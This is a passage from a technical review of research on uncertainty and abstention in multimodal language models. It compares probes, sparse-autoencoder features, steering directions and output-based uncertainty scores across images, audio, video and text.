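Ben-Levi and colleagues also suspect that answers given without using the image come from two processes. In one, the model relies on what is usually true of such questions. In the other, it internally constructs visual content that isn't there. They have not yet tested this distinction by intervening on the model. In samples from six models on TRAPSBench, 87% to 99% of the answers to unanswerable cases did describe something the video did not show.

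### Failing to see and failing to know

A model may also fail on an answerable visual question, either because it doesn't recognize what the picture shows or because it doesn't know the relevant fact. *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues, 2026) separated these causes in four open-weight models, using questions such as where a pictured actor comes from.

They first asked the model whether the picture showed the correct person, place or species, then repeated the question with three wrong names. A model passed if it accepted the right name and rejected the others. When a model recognized the subject but answered the original question wrongly, they asked that question again with the name included. A correct answer now meant that the model had stored the fact but couldn't retrieve it from the picture, while another wrong answer suggested that it lacked the fact.

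Missing facts were the most common problem, accounting for 51% to 64% of cases involving plants and animals and about 37% of those involving celebrities, landmarks, logos and paintings. Recognition failures made up 6% to 26% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. In another 13% to 21%, the model knew the fact but could not retrieve it from the picture.

The datasets contained only clear pictures, so Vo and colleagues also created cases of poor visual evidence. They took pictures that a model recognized and made them progressively blurrier, noisier and coarser until it no longer recognized them.

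They then trained probes to make each distinction before the model began its answer. They scored the probes by PR-AUC, which summarizes the share of flagged cases that are genuine as a probe flags more cases. Random guessing would give a score equal to the share of positive cases, which differs between rows. The figures are for linear probes, averaged over the four models.

| Distinction | Last image position | Last eight prompt positions | Random |
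|---|---|---|---|
| Recognized or unrecognized subject | 0.867 | 0.794 | 0.745 |
| Unfamiliar subject or degraded picture | 0.970 | 0.659 | 0.314 |
| Right or wrong answer, after recognition | 0.360 | 0.627 | 0.296 |
| Missing fact or fact not retrieved | 0.332 | 0.523 | 0.498 |

Information about missing visual evidence is clearest at the image, while information about missing knowledge is clearest at the end of the prompt. However, the probe's score of 0.970 is less informative than it looks, because all the pictures in one class were artificially degraded and none in the other were. The probe may have detected blur or noise rather than their effect on recognition.

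As with the recordings in the previous experiments, the hidden state at the last image position can't depend on the question if the question comes later in the prompt. That would explain why a probe there barely predicts whether the answer will be right.

A single classifier for all five outcomes (the four kinds of failure, plus success) that used one set of features averaged 0.412, while separate probes that each used the best position averaged 0.492. The causes of failure therefore don't all appear in the same place. A common signal of *risk* is still possible, because a model could represent that it is likely to be wrong without representing why.

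*Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?* (Ashok, Chaubey et al., 2025) provides some evidence of such a signal. Models recalled about half as many facts when an image, rather than text, identified the subject. Probes on the hidden states flagged unreliable answers with over 92% accuracy and also worked on a visual question-answering task without retraining. On that task, using the probes increased the share of questions the model answered by 7.87 percentage points and lowered its error rate by 0.9 points.

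Neither study trained a probe on named subjects and tested it on pictured ones. Vo and colleagues' data would suit such a test because each question exists in both forms. If both forms share a correctness signal, a probe trained on activations at the end of the named prompt should also predict errors on the pictured version. It should do best where the model lacks the fact, since that problem is the same in both. The named questions include no failures to recognize a pictured subject, so the probe would have to detect those failures through their later effects.

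### Training for calibration on one modality

If the modalities share an uncertainty signal, teaching a model to express confidence accurately in one of them might help in the others. *Unified Multimodal Uncertain Inference* (2026) tested this with Qwen2.5-Omni-3B. The model receives a statement along with a text, audio recording or video, and estimates the probability that the statement is true given that evidence. The researchers added 100 special tokens for different confidence levels and calculated the estimate as a weighted average of those levels.

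They trained one version on text, one on sound, one on video and one on all three. The table gives the mean squared difference from human probability judgments, so lower is better. The last row shows a larger version of the model without this training.

| Training data | Text | Video, picture only | Video, sound only | Video with sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.050 | 0.162 | 0.224 | 0.159 |
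| Sound | 0.081 | 0.224 | 0.370 | 0.222 |
| Video | 0.105 | 0.130 | 0.163 | 0.131 |
| All three | 0.057 | 0.078 | 0.084 | 0.079 |
| None (7-billion-parameter model) | 0.114 | 0.141 | 0.143 | 0.152 |

Training on any one modality lowered the error on text compared with the untrained model. But training on text raised the error on pictures and sound, and training on sound raised it on pictures. The comparison is rough because there are no figures for the 3-billion-parameter model before training.

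The version trained on sound had the worst error in the table, 0.370, when tested on the soundtracks of the videos, even though the modality was the same. A model that always answered 50% could not have an error above 0.25, so this version was often confidently wrong. It was trained on captioned sound recordings but tested on videos of news events. Each modality came from a different dataset, so the change of dataset may also explain much of the increase in error elsewhere in the table.

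Joint training reduced the error on silent video to 0.078, compared with 0.130 for training on video alone, but made performance on text slightly worse. The model may have learned something about confidence from text and sound that also applies to pictures, or it may just have benefited from more varied training data.

These errors are in the probabilities a model reports, and they could be large even if the model has a shared internal signal. The correctness probe trained on French questions still ranked Russian answers well when its probabilities were badly off. Mean squared error penalizes both a shifted scale and a poor ranking, so AUROCs for each version would help separate the two. A system that turns one internal signal into a reported probability would probably need examples from every modality it handles.

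### Features that respond to one modality

Researchers can also use sparse autoencoders to look for shared signals without deciding in advance what to search for. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a large dictionary of features and rewrites each hidden state as a combination of a few of them. A shared uncertainty signal might appear as a feature that is active for both doubtful sentences and dark photographs. In practice, features are often active only for images or only for text.

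*Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings* (Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) examined this separation in six encoders that match images with captions. The researchers modified the autoencoder's training to favor features that are similarly active in both modalities. A small set of shared features then accounted for all the match between images and text. The features limited to one modality explained the offset between image and text vectors, and removing them eliminated this offset without hurting performance.

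The separation also depends on the method. Dhimoïla and colleagues created artificial data with features known to be the same in both modalities, then scored how well autoencoders recovered the pattern of feature use. The standard version scored 0.29 and the modified one 0.52, where higher is better. The two versions performed equally well when the features did differ, so the modified training did not seem to create false shared features. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) likewise found that standard autoencoders split their dictionaries by modality, while a method that selects features one at a time found more features that responded to both. Failing to find a shared uncertainty feature with a standard autoencoder would therefore be weak evidence that none exists.

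Those encoders don't generate answers, and the evidence from models that do is thinner. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) compared the features most active in LLaVA 1.5 for an image of an object with those most active for text about the same kind of object. The features overlapped for most of the objects examined, but the result was preliminary and qualitative.

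*Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that in a 24-layer text-to-speech model, 40.9% of features responded to both text and audio at layer 14, but only 4.1% did at layer 20, where the model was preparing its sound output. A shared uncertainty signal might similarly exist in the middle layers but be hard to find in later layers that specialize in producing one kind of output.

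None of these studies looked for features related to uncertainty. Even if researchers found some, matching labels would not be enough to show that the modalities share a representation. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) warns that features with the same label in two modalities can differ in direction or in their effects on the model. One feature might be active for vague sentences and another for dark photographs, and a researcher could reasonably label both "uncertainty" even if only the first affected whether the model abstains.

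## Does steering with a direction from one modality change abstention in another?

In TRAPSBench, a probe trained on blocked views can detect some faulty questions, but the information it uses may never affect whether the model abstains. Similarly, the disagreement signal in Cho and Park's models had almost no influence on the models' answers. Steering can test whether such information affects behavior. If a direction found with faulty questions changes how often a model declines questions about videos, then that direction, or something that overlaps with it, influences behavior in both cases.

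### Steering across four kinds of fault

Pramono and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-VL-8B. For each of the benchmark's four kinds of fault, they computed a difference-of-means direction at layer 20 from 50 or 100 pairs of answerable and unanswerable cases. They then added the direction to the hidden states at every position, at strengths (α) of 2, 5 and 10, while the model answered questions from a different dataset. Adding it should make the model abstain more on answerable cases, and subtracting it should make the model abstain less on unanswerable ones. They tested eight combinations of source and target, with 50 pairs each, and the benchmark's panel of language models judged the replies.

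Steering raised abstention much more when the prompt included an instruction to say "I don't know" if the evidence was insufficient. With that instruction, steering at full strength raised abstention on answerable cases from 11% to 54%, averaged over the eight combinations. Directions computed under a prompt with the same instruction raised it to 60%. Under the standard prompt, which requests a final answer and has no mention of abstaining, the rate rose only from 0% to 1%. Subtracting the directions lowered abstention on unanswerable cases under both prompts, from 67% to about 30% with the instruction and from 10% to 4% without it.

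Pramono and colleagues conclude that the signal exists under both prompts but that the standard prompt keeps the model from expressing it. The directions computed with and without the instruction were indeed almost identical, with cosines of 0.94 to 0.97. However, the instruction also contains the words "I don't know", so weaker steering may be enough to produce them.

### Which directions work on which videos

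Directions from ordinary scenes, where the fault was a blocked view or a question about an unobservable detail, raised abstention to 75% on average. Directions from chaotic scenes, where the video stopped early or the question had a false premise, raised it to only 15%. (The individual results average 82% and 26%, so this summary may cover a different set of runs.)

Pramono and colleagues suggest that a wall makes the lack of evidence obvious, so the model represents that lack in a general way, whereas a video that stops early still looks intact. They also point out that the directions for blocked views, unobservable details and false premises have cosines of 0.19 to 0.25 with one another, while the direction for chaotic scenes is nearly perpendicular to all three, with cosines between −0.05 and 0.08.

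These averages mix the effect of the direction with the effect of the target. Three of the four combinations that used directions from ordinary scenes targeted chaotic scenes, while three of the four that used directions from chaotic scenes targeted ordinary ones. The next table separates the two effects, showing the percentage of answerable cases that the model declined at full steering strength with the prompt that allowed "I don't know".

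| Source of the direction | Answerable chaotic scenes | Answerable ordinary scenes |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 18 | 0 |
| Blocked view (ordinary scenes) | 90 | 46 |
| Unobservable detail (ordinary scenes) | 100 | 48 |
| Video stops early (chaotic scenes) | 70 | 2 |
| False premise (chaotic scenes) | 96 | 4 |

The 46% and 70% figures come from steering the model on a dataset with that dataset's own direction, and the researchers measured both by searching the replies for keywords.

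All four directions worked on chaotic scenes. The highest abstention rate, 100%, came from a direction based on questions about unobservable details in intact videos. Only the directions from ordinary scenes worked on ordinary scenes. The obviousness of the fault doesn't explain this, because a false premise is a very obvious fault, yet its direction raised abstention on ordinary scenes to only 4%. A simpler reading is that the model is easy to steer on chaotic scenes but responds on ordinary scenes only to directions computed from similar ones. With this prompt, the model already declined 18% of the answerable chaotic cases, and in a later evaluation it answered only about half of them correctly. It may have been close to abstaining on many of them before any steering.

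The cosines don't predict these results either. The direction for blocked views is almost perpendicular to the direction for chaotic scenes, yet it caused more abstention on chaotic scenes than their own direction did (90% against 70%). Both directions may influence a common decision to abstain in later layers. Steering with the blocked-view direction can't have worked by making an answerable video resemble one that stops too early, at least not along the direction that separates the two at layer 20. The false-premise direction has cosines of about 0.2 with both directions from ordinary scenes, but it barely increased abstention on those scenes.

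### Removing abstention across pictures and questions

The results in the table cover answerable cases, where neither the video nor the question is faulty. They show that a direction from faulty questions can cause abstention, but not that it affects how the model responds to missing visual evidence. Testing that requires the results for unanswerable cases, where the researchers subtracted the directions. This table gives the percentage of cases the model declined.

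| Source of the direction | Fault in the target | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| *From faulty questions to faulty videos* | | | |
| Unobservable detail | Video stops early | 76 | 4 |
| False premise | Video stops early | 76 | 18 |
| Unobservable detail | Blocked view | 46 | 14 |
| False premise | Blocked view | 46 | 28 |
| *From faulty videos to faulty questions* | | | |
| Blocked view | False premise | 90 | 60 |
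| Video stops early | Unobservable detail | 100 | 90 |
| *Between faulty videos* | | | |
| Blocked view | Video stops early | 76 | 0 |
| Video stops early | Blocked view | 46 | 40 |

Steering with directions learned from faulty questions removed much of the model's abstention on faulty videos. With 50 cases per row, each percentage has a sampling error of up to 7 points, but most of the drops are much larger. This is the best evidence so far that a signal learned from one source of the deficit affects abstention when the deficit comes from another.

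The effect was weaker from vision to text. Subtracting the blocked-view direction eliminated abstention on videos that stop early, but the model still declined 60% of the questions with false premises. The model can detect a false premise from the wording alone, so it may have at least two mechanisms for declining a question, and subtracting a direction for missing visual evidence may disable only one of them.

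### Gemma and LLaVA

Pramono and colleagues repeated the experiment with Gemma 4 E4B and LLaVA-Video-7B. They computed each direction under the prompt that allowed "I don't know", then added it to answerable cases and subtracted it from unanswerable ones. The figures below are the percentages of cases the models declined before and after steering at full strength.

| Model | Layer | Answerable, standard prompt | Answerable, "I don't know" allowed | Unanswerable, "I don't know" allowed |
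|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 20 | 0 → 1 | 11 → 60 | 67 → 27 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 35 | 3 → 20 | 25 → 57 | 78 → 65 |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 28 | 13 → 51 | 16 → 50 | 52 → 28 |

Steering changed abstention in all three models, but the prompt strongly influenced the effect only in Qwen. The effect was somewhat smaller under the standard prompt in Gemma and the same under both prompts in LLaVA.

Directions from ordinary scenes raised Gemma's abstention from 35% to 84%, while directions from chaotic scenes raised it from 15% to 29%. In LLaVA, the two increases were similar to each other (19% to 54% and 13% to 47%). The appendix indicates that in these two models, each direction was applied only to the kind of scene it came from. The results therefore can't separate the effect of the direction from that of the scene, and they don't test transfer between kinds of scene.

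A second run with Gemma, which allowed shorter replies, makes the results harder to interpret. Adding the blocked-view direction raised abstention on answerable ordinary scenes from 24% to 60%, while adding the direction for unobservable details raised it only to 32%. When subtracted, the direction for unobservable details had the larger effect, lowering abstention on blocked views from 70% to 36%, while the blocked-view direction lowered it only to 68%. If both directions captured the same uncertainty signal, the one that was better at adding abstention should also have been better at removing it. Neither direction had much effect on abstention on faulty questions, which stayed between 86% and 92%.

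The similarity between directions also differs between models. In Gemma, directions for faulty videos and faulty questions from the same kind of scene have cosines of 0.48 and 0.55, about twice the highest value in Qwen. In LLaVA, no two directions have a cosine above 0.32, and the directions for blocked views and unobservable details have a cosine of only 0.09.

### Uncertainty, or only a readiness to refuse?

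Pramono and colleagues acknowledge that their directions might capture a general hedging style instead of uncertainty, and rely on several kinds of indirect evidence against this.

Directions computed without the instruction to say "I don't know" steered the model almost as well as the others. Under the standard benchmark prompt, the model declined only about 10% of unanswerable cases. The researchers recorded its hidden states under a simpler prompt, but if it behaved similarly there, these directions mostly reflect cases that the model went on to answer, so they can't consist mainly of preparation for a refusal.

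The researchers don't report steering with random directions of the same length, which would be an important control. On ordinary scenes, the directions from chaotic scenes partly serve as that control, because they had the same length and almost no effect. On chaotic scenes, every direction worked, so a random one might have worked too.

The other missing control is for selectivity. The researchers added the directions only to answerable cases, so they can't tell whether a moderate push affects doubtful cases before clear ones. Even at the lowest strength, the blocked-view direction raised abstention on answerable chaotic scenes from 18% to 56%. They could test the same push on the unanswerable scenes without new data. If the model declined nearly all of them, the direction would look like a measure of doubt. If abstention rose by similar amounts on both kinds of scene, a general readiness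 to refuse would be the better explanation.

The steering results also come from the original version of the benchmark, in which 226 pairs of ordinary scenes shared only 147 distinct answerable clips. Pramono and colleagues could not repeat the steering on the corrected version because of a software incompatibility. Duplicate clips wouldn't create an effect of this size, but they mean 50 pairs can contain fewer than 50 independent cases.

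### Steering a few sparse features

In *Dr. No*, Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) included both of these controls in some form. They steered with features from sparse autoencoders, which had 32,768 features per layer for their main model, LLaVA 1.6 Mistral 7B.

To find relevant features, they built 25,000 multiple-choice questions about images, each with an "Unanswerable" option. Four-fifths had no valid answer, because the image belonged to a different question, the object was absent, the question had a false premise, or the right option was missing. They kept only the cases the model handled correctly, then looked for features that were more active when it abstained or more active when it answered. At layer 24, the best single feature separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.998. Because the researchers measured this feature just before the model chose an option, it may reflect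 the choice more than the lack of evidence.

They then steered with the top three features of each kind:

h′ = h + g·α(v_A − v_C)

Here v_A is the sum of the directions for the three abstention features, v_C is the sum for the three answering features, and g is a gate between 0 and 1. The gate opens when the abstention features are already active. By its formula, in the data used to find the features, an average abstention case gets 88% of the full push and an average answered case 12%. The steering is selective by design, because it mostly amplifies an existing tendency to abstain.

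Hasanov and colleagues tested the method on MM-UPD, which pairs each solvable question with an unsolvable version. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the model answered the solvable question correctly and declined to answer the unsolvable one. The last column shows the best result from rejecting answers whose measured uncertainty was too high.

| Fault | No steering | Steering | Best rejection by uncertainty |
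|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer missing from the options | 24.6 | 30.2 | 41.3 |
| Options don't fit the question | 37.2 | 45.5 | 49.4 |
| Question doesn't fit the image | 53.4 | 57.6 | 54.9 |

Steering helped with every kind of fault, but it beat rejection by uncertainty only when the question didn't fit the image. The improvement depended on the choice of features. Steering the selected features raised the average of the three rows from 38.4% to 44.4%, while steering randomly chosen features gave 38.1%.

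MM-UPD may be a poor test of whether a model uses the image, though. *From Knowing to Abstaining* found that a probe given only the questions and options separated MM-UPD's answerable and unanswerable cases with 90% accuracy. The same kind of probe was only 54% accurate on UNK-VQA, so that dataset is a better test.

On UNK-VQA, steering raised correct abstention from 33.2% to 50.3% and lowered correct answers from 37.5% to 31.5%. The harmonic mean of the two, which is high only if both are high, rose from 35.2 to 38.7. Much of this gain requires no internal signal. Adding a constant to the score of the "Unanswerable" option, which only makes abstention more likely, produced a harmonic mean of 38.0 at the best setting. On MM-UPD, this method averaged at most about 41%, so steering was more selective there.

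Hasanov and colleagues also reworded the abstention option to check that they weren't just making the word "Unanswerable" more likely. They report that the harmonic mean rose by 3.3 to 3.6 points for all three wordings. But for "The image does not provide enough information", the accuracies they list imply that it fell from 38.4 to 36.4, so either those accuracies or the reported means must be wrong.

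For text, the researchers used another model, Qwen3.5-2B, with features found using unanswerable mathematics problems. Steering raised the average harmonic mean on mathematics from 71.1 to 77.6. It did not help on MuSiQue, where the model must combine several facts, and a simple baseline did better. The text and image experiments don't test transfer between modalities because they used different models with separately chosen features. Steering also improved Qwen3.5-2B's results on the image benchmarks, but the paper doesn't specify where those features came from. Steering Qwen3.5-2B on images with the features from mathematics would test transfer directly.

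Hasanov and colleagues conclude that no single direction governs abstention and that different sources of unanswerability have their own signals. Their uneven results fit this view but don't establish it. The weakest result was for questions whose right answer was missing from the options, even though the data used to find features included 5,000 such questions. The researchers kept only the questions that the model already declined to answer, which may have left few of this type. In that case, the features would capture little about missing answers, even if the model represented them in the same way as other sources of unanswerability.

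These findings are compatible with those from TRAPSBench because the two experiments measured different things. Pramono and colleagues measured whether a direction could produce or remove abstention, while Hasanov and colleagues measured whether steering improved the model's choice of which questions to decline. A direction that raises abstention on every question would produce abstention without improving that choice. A model could have several separate uncertainty signals that trigger the same abstention mechanism.

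### Choosing the layer

Steering can also fail because researchers apply it at the wrong layer. Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, studied this for emotion in three omni-modal models: Qwen2.5-Omni, Phi-4-Multimodal and MiniCPM-o 4.5. They used 375 texts, recordings and images that expressed anger, calm, fear, joy or sadness.

In Qwen2.5-Omni, probes trained on one modality classified emotions in the others better than chance in all six combinations. Probes trained on recordings and on images classified the emotion of texts with accuracies of 0.56 and 0.57, respectively, where chance is 0.20. Wang and colleagues also found that a probe lost 16 percentage points of accuracy when applied to a different text dataset, and that changing the modality lowered accuracy by another 26.

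For steering, the researchers added a direction for joy and had another model estimate the probability that the generated text expressed joy.

| Layers steered in Qwen2.5-Omni | Increase in joy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 14, 18 and 22 together | 0.549 | 0.393 to 0.693 |
| 18 | 0.152 | −0.004 to 0.313 |
| 27, where probes worked best | 0.021 | −0.078 to 0.128 |

Wang and colleagues describe this as a 26-fold gap between the best layers for steering and the best layer for probing. But that figure compares four layers with one, and the gap is about sevenfold when one layer is used in each case. Both ratios are very uncertain because the effect at layer 27 may be zero. A larger test of all 28 layers supports the basic finding more firmly, since steering's effect peaked between layers 17 and 20 for three emotions and was close to zero in the last three layers.

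Across the three models, steering worked best between 48% and 74% of the way through the network, while probes worked best at depths ranging from 29% to 100%. The evidence that the models share a best range for steering is weak, however, because steering four layers of MiniCPM-o 4.5 had no clear effect (0.022, with an interval that includes zero).

The same joy direction worked in Qwen2.5-Omni for text-only prompts, prompts with a recording and prompts with an image, with increases of 0.55, 0.67 and 0.33 respectively. Wang and colleagues appear to have computed the direction from all three modalities together, so this result doesn't show that a direction from text alone would work on recordings.

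The findings about layers may apply only partly to uncertainty, because emotion is a property of the input that a model can express directly in its wording, while uncertainty concerns whether the model can answer at all. They do show that a failed steering test at the layer where a probe works best is weak evidence against a shared signal. The null result for MiniCPM-o 4.5 also matters for speech, because He and colleagues' text-trained probe predicted errors on spoken questions in the same model. That probe's success doesn't imply that steering along its direction would change how the model answers.

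The depth band may not apply to abstention. Layer 20 of Qwen3-VL-8B, about 56% of the way through the model, falls inside it. But when Pramono and colleagues compared three layers in Gemma, layer 17 had no effect and layer 35, about 83% of the way through, had the largest effect. Researchers who steer for uncertainty should test a range of layers on separate data instead of relying on the probe or the band.

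### Connecting the signal to the answer

Steering can change whether a model abstains, but without steering, models that have a signal of whether a question is answerable often answer anyway. *From Knowing to Abstaining* measured this gap with questions about unedited photographs, after the researchers removed questions whose wording gave away whether they were answerable. When asked the unanswerable questions directly, eight open-weight models declined to answer 11% of them on average, and three closed models declined 16%. When asked whether those questions were answerable, the open-weight models correctly said no 78% of the time and the closed models 95%.

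Part of that increase came from the models saying no more often in general. In this format, the open-weight models also rejected 23% of the answerable questions, up from 0% when they answered directly, and the closed models rejected 32%, up from 2%. Even so, the models were much better at separating answerable from unanswerable questions than their direct answers suggested.

In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, judging questions and preparing to answer them seem to share an answerability direction. The researchers computed the direction from hidden states recorded while the model judged questions. It had an AUROC of 0.90 on states recorded while the model prepared to answer, compared with 0.92 on states from the judging format. The truth directions in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, by contrast, became almost perpendicular when the prompt asked for a judgement.

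A model can express doubt in its written reasoning and still answer the question. Pramono and colleagues examined about 100 answers to unanswerable questions from each of several models. In the three models with longer written reasoning, the reasoning expressed doubt that the final answer left out in 17% to 24% of cases. Qwen3-VL Think had the highest rate, and it declined 72% of false premises, compared with 82% for the version without extended reasoning. But in Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning raised abstention by 4 to 13 percentage points.

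In one attempt to close the gap, *From Knowing to Abstaining* trained the model so that its hidden states for direct answers matched those for explicit judgements along the answerability direction. This raised the share of correct decisions to answer or abstain only from 76.7% to 77.3%. The gain was small because the position along the direction influenced the choice between answering and abstaining only indirectly.

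Rep2Act, the method that worked, has the model begin its response with a token for "answerable" or "unanswerable". The choice depends on both the model's token probabilities and a classifier that reads its hidden states. Training also rewards explanations and answers that match the token. On the new benchmark, where guessing would score 50%, correct decisions rose from 56.7% to 86.3% in the 3-billion-parameter model and from 59.3% to 88.7% in the 7-billion-parameter one.

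The improvement depended heavily on the type of question. On two other benchmarks, the 3-billion-parameter model made the right decision 57% and 55% of the time, compared with 53% and 51% before training. The score it used to decide had an AUROC of 0.93 on the new benchmark but only about 0.57 on the other two. Rep2Act connected an answerability signal to the model's behavior, but that signal was only slightly better than chance on unfamiliar images and questions, even though the modality was the same.

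## Is an internal signal more useful than uncertainty measured from outputs?

An operator may not need a shared internal signal to catch errors on photographs, recordings and typed questions. Multimodal models usually produce text whatever the input, so a method that examines only the outputs can handle every kind of input. It can measure the probabilities the model assigns to its words, ask the model how confident it is, or compare several answers to the same question. *Walking Through Uncertainty* (2026), for example, applies semantic entropy and P(True), both developed for text, to models that take in audio. If such a method worked, that wouldn't show that the model has a shared signal, but a probe would have to offer something extra to justify the labels and access to the model's internals that it requires.

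### How UMPIRE scores a set of answers

Lau, Dao and colleagues (2026), in *UMPIRE*, developed a method that needs no graded answers. It has four steps:

1. The model answers the same question k times, with enough randomness for its answers to vary.
2. For each answer, the method takes the model's last-layer vector at the end of the answer and scales it to length 1.
3. It calculates pᵢ, the probability the model assigned to the whole answer, and uses 1 − pᵢ as a measure of doubt.
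4. It combines the vectors and the doubts into one score:

V = (1/2k) log det(ΦΦᵀ + εI) + (α/k) Σ(1 − pᵢ)

The rows of Φ are the k answer vectors, so ΦΦᵀ contains the cosine between every pair of answers. Its determinant is the square of the volume that the vectors span. For two answers with cosine c, the determinant is 1 − c², which is 0 if the vectors are identical and 1 if they are perpendicular. The small constant ε keeps the logarithm finite when all the answers are the same.

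The second term, before it is weighted by α, estimates the probability that two random answers would differ. The average of 1 − pᵢ is 0.5 if a model answers "viola" half the time and "violin" half the time, and 0 if it always answers "viola". This term treats "viola" and "a viola" as different answers, but the first term partly corrects for this because their vectors should be close together. Lau and colleagues use ungraded questions to choose an α that puts the two terms on a similar scale.

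UMPIRE uses internal vectors only to compare answers to the same question, so it could work even if the model represented uncertainty about photographs and about recordings along unrelated directions.

Lau and colleagues' formula detected wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.80 on five sets of image questions and 0.85 on two sets of audio questions, and an AUROC of 0.81 on one set of video questions. Semantic entropy scored 0.77, 0.85 and 0.73, respectively. Lau and colleagues used a different model for each modality, so these results show that the formula works for images, audio and video, but not whether any one model's uncertainty is comparable across them.

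Sampling even a few answers helps a lot. On one set of image questions, UMPIRE reached an AUROC of 0.85 with two sampled answers, compared with 0.63 for the best score based on a single answer. The time per question rose from 0.23 to 0.56 seconds. Fifty answers took 8.4 seconds and raised the AUROC only to 0.88.

Like semantic entropy, UMPIRE can't detect an error that the model makes every time with high probability, because both terms in its score are then low. A probe on hidden states can still detect such errors, as it did when Qwen2-Audio invented answers about recordings.

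### Methods that run on every modality but don't always work

Some methods don't need access to the model's internals. *Uncertainty-o* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) alters the input slightly, for instance by blurring an image, changing a recording's pitch or dropping video frames, and measures how much the answers vary in meaning. This works with closed models too, but not very well. The AUROC was 0.64 to 0.68 on images, 0.52 to 0.67 on video and 0.57 to 0.78 on audio.

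*Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (Ghinassi, Nguyen and Ong, 2026) uses a separate encoder that maps text, images, video and sound into one space. The omnimodal model answers each question six times and writes out its reasoning. Another model splits the reasoning into steps, and the encoder compares each step with the images and recordings in the question. The grounding score is each step's similarity to its closest input, averaged over all steps. Other scores measure how smoothly one step leads to the next. Answers with better scores count for more in a vote.

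The next table compares how well the grounding method, UMPIRE and self-consistency detect wrong answers, measured by AUROC. Self-consistency is the share of the six answers that agree with the most common one. For Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a closed model, UMPIRE used MiniCPM-o 4.5 to process the answers.

| Model and method | Audio | Images or video | Both, multiple choice | Both, open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
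| *MiniCPM-o 4.5* | | | | |
| Self-consistency | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| UMPIRE | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Grounding | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| *Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite* | | | | |
| Self-consistency | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| UMPIRE | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Grounding | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.67 |

Every method's performance depends on the modality. On audio questions, Gemini's more consistent answers were slightly more likely to be wrong, so using consistency to predict correctness would have been worse than chance. UMPIRE was the best of the three methods on audio alone in both models, but in MiniCPM-o 4.5 it lost much of its advantage over chance when an open-ended question combined sound and vision.

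The external encoder adds little beyond self-consistency. When Ghinassi and colleagues compared only questions with the same level of agreement, the grounding method's AUROC for Gemini on visual questions fell from 0.73 to 0.58. A control experiment suggests that the encoder still detects something about the media. In all eight combinations of model and question type, a related grounding score worked better with a question's own images and recordings than with another question's, but the average difference was only 0.027.

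### Short and long answers need different methods

Answer length also determines which method works. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal LLMs* (Seifi, Dorovatas and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve open-weight vision-language models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. The table shows the average AUROCs for detecting wrong answers, and its cost column counts passes through the model, including the original answer.

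| Method | Cost | Short answers | Sentences | Long answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence stated as a number | 1 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Highest token entropy, low temperature | 1 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Highest token entropy, temperature 1 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| P(True) | 2 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Semantic entropy, ten samples | 11 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Kernel language entropy, ten samples | 11 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.74 |

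Token entropy measures how evenly the model spreads probability over possible next tokens. It nearly matched the best method on short answers, but only when measured in a second pass at a higher temperature. The low temperature used for the original answer puts almost all the probability on one token, which hides the model's uncertainty. For long answers, no single token matters much, and comparing the meanings of several answers works better. Semantic entropy sorts the answers into separate groups by meaning, while kernel language entropy uses graded similarities between them.

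P(True) was best for sentences and improved with model size, from an average AUROC of 0.66 in the smallest models to 0.75 in the largest. Asking the models to state their confidence as a number was much less useful. They gave the maximum confidence in 80.7% of the replies with a readable number, whether or not the answer was right, and 9.6% of replies had no readable number. Both problems persisted in larger models.

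Choosing the method by answer length gave the best results. Seifi and colleagues used token entropy for answers of up to five words and P(True) for longer ones. They also flagged any question that the model declined when the prompt allowed it to reply "UNKNOWN". This raised the AUROC to 0.81, 0.79 and 0.74 for the three lengths, but required three passes. If at most 20% of the answers it gave could be wrong, the system could answer only 36% of the questions that call for long answers, compared with 70% for a perfect ranking.

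Answer length can also distort comparisons between modalities. If a benchmark requires one-word answers about photographs but full descriptions of recordings, token entropy may appear to work poorly for sound when the problem is the longer answers.

### Sending risky spoken questions to a stronger model

The best evidence that an internal signal is useful in practice comes from the routing system He and colleagues built around MiniCPM-o 4.5. When the model switches from listening to speaking, a logistic probe on layer 22 estimates the risk that the answer will be wrong. If the risk is low, the model answers immediately. Otherwise, the system tells the user it needs a moment and sends a transcript to GPT-5.5, which can search the web. MiniCPM-o then speaks GPT-5.5's answer.

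The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the system escalated about half the questions. The random figures assume the same escalation rate.

| Questions | MiniCPM-o alone | Random escalation | Probe | Always GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 240 mixed questions | 42.1 | 60.8 | 69.2 | 79.6 |
| Average of four outside sets | 59.4 | 76.0 | 83.2 | 90.2 |

Most of the improvement comes from using a stronger model. On the mixed questions, random escalation accounts for about 19 of the 27 points gained, and the probe's choices add the other 8. Those 8 points may not require any signal about individual questions. Factual, knowledge and trick questions make up exactly half of the set, and GPT-5.5 helps most on them. Based on the accuracies for each category, a rule that escalated all three would score about 71%, slightly more than the probe. The 7-point advantage on the outside sets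 is more convincing because the comparison with random escalation uses each set's own escalation rate, so recognizing which set a question came from would not help.

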